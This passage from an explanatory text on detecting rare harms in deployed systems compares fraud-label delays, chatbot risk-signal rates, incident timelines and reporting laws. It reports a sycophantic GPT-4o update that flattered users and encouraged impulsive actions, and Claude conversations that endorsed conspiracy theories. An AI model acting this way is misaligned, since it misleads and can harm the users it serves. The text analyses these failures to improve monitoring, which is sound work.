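Pinterest uses its sampled labels only for measurement. Card companies also train their detectors on the labels they collect, which come from two sources. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes the process at a payment company. Investigators call the holders of the most suspicious cards and label the recent transactions on those cards. For all other transactions, the company waits for customers to dispute a charge. After a set period, such as a month, it counts undisputed transactions as genuine.

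The researchers replayed more than 75 million online purchases made by European cardholders between September 2013 and May 2015, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after seven days. Their method trains one classifier on the investigators' quick labels and another on the late ones, then averages the two risk scores. The table shows the results for the larger of the two datasets.

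| Labels used for training | Fraudulent cards among the 100 checked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and late, in separate classifiers | 37 | 0.94 |
| Quick only | 32 | 0.87 |
| All labels, with no delay | 30 | 0.96 |
| Quick and late, pooled in one classifier | 25 | 0.91 |
| Late only | 25 | 0.94 |

The separate and pooled methods had the same labelled transactions, so the gain from 25 to 37 came from how each method used them. The company processed about 185,000 transactions a day, so late labels far outnumber quick ones in a pooled training set. The quick labels are more recent and concern the kind of suspicious case investigators have to decide. The separate classifiers also found more fraud than a classifier with no label delay, although that classifier used only seven days of data. AUROC would have been a poor guide here, because the classifier trained on quick labels had the lowest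 AUROC but found the second-highest number of fraudulent cards.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to correct for how the system selects cases for investigation. They gave each quickly labelled transaction a lower weight the higher its estimated chance of selection. This reduced the number of fraudulent cards found from 32 to 26. The riskiest transactions are the most likely to be selected, so they received the lowest weights, even though ranking them correctly mattered most. This kind of weighting is better suited to estimating the total amount of fraud than to ranking the most suspicious cases. It also cannot account for the many transactions that are never selected when a system investigates only the top 100 cards.

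Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to check transactions that are probably genuine, because each such check leaves a riskier case unexamined. This would make random audits difficult in practice, so an operator may need separate reviewers for them. A later study, *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), keeps the two classifiers and adds a method for choosing which transactions to label.

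Like card fraud teams, AI developers get a few quick labels from review and many late or missing ones, so training separate models on the quick and late labels is worth trying. But late labels are much better in card fraud, because cardholders receive a list of their transactions and lose money if they overlook a fraudulent one. A chatbot user may not notice a harmful answer or may have asked for it, and the victim may be someone else. Counting undisputed cases as harmless after a month is a reasonable approximation for card payments, but not for a chatbot whose users report few harms.

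The replay could compare classifiers fairly only because the data eventually contained a label for every transaction. On live traffic, investigators would have checked only the cards flagged by the classifier in use, and there would have been no prompt labels for the other cards that the alternative classifiers would have flagged. The final labels are still imperfect because a fraud that neither the company nor the customer noticed counts as a genuine transaction.

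### Rejections too scattered to learn from

A review system can also collect many labels and learn nothing from them. *Dynamic Bidirectional Pattern Memory* (2026) studied a system in which one language model proposes medical facts extracted from patient histories and a second accepts or rejects them. The researchers added a memory meant to learn which proposals the second model usually rejects, so that a simple filter could catch them without another check.

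The system processed 167,034 histories and logged 785,797 rejections of proposed relations between medical concepts, nearly five per history. Yet its learned filter for relations stayed empty, because the rejections were spread over so many different forms that none recurred often enough to become a rule. A fixed set of medical rules, by contrast, caught 49,734 relations that broke those rules in 5,000 other histories, without using the second model.

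The researchers also tried five filters for answers to medical questions, and four failed. The fifth checked whether the facts extracted for a patient supported the question. It was 1.84 times as likely to flag an answer that the second model would reject as one it would accept. This signal is weak, because if the second model rejects 10% of answers, a flag raises the chance of rejection to only about 17%. If harm affects 1 output in 10,000, a signal of this strength would raise the chance of harm to less than 2 in 10,000.

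This evidence concerns large-scale learning, not harm to patients. The histories come from *PMC-Patients* (2022), a public collection of patient summaries, so the system did not handle live clinical traffic. Another model assigned the labels, not clinicians. The finding is still relevant to safety filters that learn from blocked outputs, because attackers can reword a request in many ways. A filter that learns only from exact repeats may never learn a rule. Grouping similar cases makes learning one more likely, but the filter may also block harmless cases.

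### Published rates of rare signals in chatbots

Published figures on chatbots mostly measure signs of risk in conversations, not confirmed harm. In October 2025, OpenAI gave initial estimates for three kinds of signal in ChatGPT:

| Signal | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
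| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. The three categories overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. Of 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions, had outside clinicians review them, and looked for matching conversations in its traffic. It says it must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases, and warns that the estimates may change materially. It published no error rates or confidence intervals. Because these signals are so rare, even a 0.005% false positive rate would account for half of the 0.01% figure for psychosis or mania. Missed cases could make the true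 rate higher than the estimate.

OpenAI published how much the rate of bad ChatGPT responses to these users had fallen after an update to GPT-5, but not the rate itself. It also tested the new and previous versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The table compares the reduction in undesired responses on those tests with the estimated reduction in production traffic.

| Area | Reduction on difficult tests | Reduction in production |
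|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% |

The tests predicted the direction of the change in all three areas, but overstated the improvement in two. One likely reason is that OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled imperfectly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Even an equally good new model would tend to do better on such a test, because it would fail on partly different cases. Production data avoid this bias, but they let OpenAI count only the bad responses that its monitors detect, whereas clinicians can examine every response in a test set.

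OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a higher count of weekly users, more than 900 million, but no new rates. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures for a different chatbot, based on 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers used automated ratings and summaries to study patterns without exposing users' conversations. They looked for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgments and decisions. The most common severe problem, a high potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

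Sharma and colleagues could usually identify only potential harm, not actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user later believed or did. They found some cases in which users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, or sent messages that Claude had written and later regretted sending them. But a user who never returned to the conversation would have left no such evidence.

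The figures from OpenAI and from Sharma and colleagues do not show which chatbot is safer, because they cover different problems and use different units. The choice of unit alone can greatly change a rate. For example, OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania is seven times as high by user as by message.

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe potential for these problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They measured this trend in conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, and they acknowledge that a change in who gives feedback could produce the same trend. In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. A developer who used approval as a sign of safety would therefore have judged some of the most worrying conversations to be safer than average.

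### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already made a similar mistake in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough detail to reconstruct the events:

| Date | Stage | What happened |
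|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | First signal | Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| 24–25 April | Onset | OpenAI released the update to users |
| 26–27 April | Recognition | Early usage and user feedback showed that the behaviour was not acceptable |
| Late on 27 April | First correction | OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives |
| 28–29 April | Full correction | OpenAI restored the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

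OpenAI received the first warning before any ordinary user had a problem, but overrode it because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. Its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward during training. OpenAI then tested the update in a trial with users, judging it by ratings, preferences and usage. Because the training reward and the trial both relied on user approval, the trial was a poor check on the training. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

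A larger trial would not have solved this, because more ratings would only have measured approval more precisely. Suppose users approve of 80% of responses from a flattering model and 75% from an ordinary one. With 10,000 ratings for each, the difference is more than eight standard errors, so the flattering model would almost certainly score higher. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people to the model, but anyone judging by ratings alone would still have had a reason to continue it.

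Wider use revealed problems that the trial had not. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the rollback followed widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. Such complaints describe what went wrong, which users can't do with an overall rating such as a thumbs-up. OpenAI recognised the problem about three days after the rollout began, which is fast compared with the 14-day delay in the running example. But the change was visible in ordinary conversations and affected a very large number of users. A rarer or less obvious harm could have lasted much longer.

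OpenAI has not published a count of people harmed by the update, so the timeline shows how the company detected and reversed a dangerous change in behaviour, but not how much harm the change caused. OpenAI later added sycophancy to its launch tests and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

### Claude's quality faults

Anthropic took longer to find a set of faults in August and September 2025. These faults made some of Claude's answers worse but were not safety incidents, so they are evidence about detection and not about harm. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, gives these dates:

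| Date | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | First onset | A fault began to affect a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 26 August | Second onset | Another fault began to affect some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 |
| 29 August | Worsening | The first fault began to affect more requests |
| 4–5 September | Correction | The two faults ended |
| 9 September | Public explanation | Anthropic described both faults and continued to investigate other reports |
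| 12 September | Wider recognition | Anthropic had found the causes of the reported problems and taken measures against each |
| 17 September | Closure | Anthropic closed the incident |

The first fault lasted 30 days, and its impact grew only after the first 24. Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to identify and isolate the faults, but the log does not include the date of the first report. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's technical account, explains that different faults produced a confusing mix of reports and that Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline users had noticed.

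A fault that affects few requests is hard to see in the total number of complaints. Suppose a service normally receives 1,000 complaints a day, and a fault triples the complaint rate for 1% of requests. Total complaints rise to about 1,020, a rise smaller than the usual random variation of about 32. Among the affected requests, complaints rise from 10 to 30, which would almost never happen by chance. An operator can see the fault by breaking complaints down by model and server, but has to examine many groups, and a few will look unusual even when nothing is wrong.

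Anthropic had similar trouble in March and April 2026, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes. Three changes to its coding tool and related products affected different users at different times:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, and it reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a fault that repeatedly discarded Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
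- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude worse at coding. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The 26 March fault had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and the engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

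Users had found a combination of circumstances that the tests did not cover. Observing a live service can reveal such failures because people use it in ways nobody planned for. It is much less effective at identifying causes, since several things usually change at once. To assess the instruction about short answers, Anthropic removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company then removed the instruction. Only a controlled comparison like this could separate the effect of one line from the other changes.

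Many real harms may take longer to detect than these quality incidents did. A programmer whose tool becomes forgetful notices quickly and has a reason to complain, while a user who receives a false but welcome answer may not notice the error or have any reason to report it. Anthropic also received reports from many people about the same few faults, whereas isolated harmful answers with different causes would be harder to connect.

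### Legal deadlines for incident reports

New laws require some developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. As the trade publication The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 has since January 2026 required incident reports within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

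These reports could become a useful source of confirmed cases, but they will arrive late. A developer can report only what it has discovered, so a legal deadline cannot shorten the time between a harm and its discovery. If a developer discovers a harm after 14 days, as in the running example, the authorities might learn of it on day 17 under the New York deadline and on day 29 under the Californian one.

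The reports will also be highly selective, since they will cover only incidents that a developer has noticed and judged serious enough to qualify, and New York's rule leaves out smaller companies. Neither the sycophantic update nor the quality faults would clearly have qualified. Reports could increase because systems have become more dangerous, because monitoring has improved, or because the law is being read more broadly. To tell these causes apart, the authorities would also need to know how many outputs each developer had released and how thoroughly it had looked for harm.
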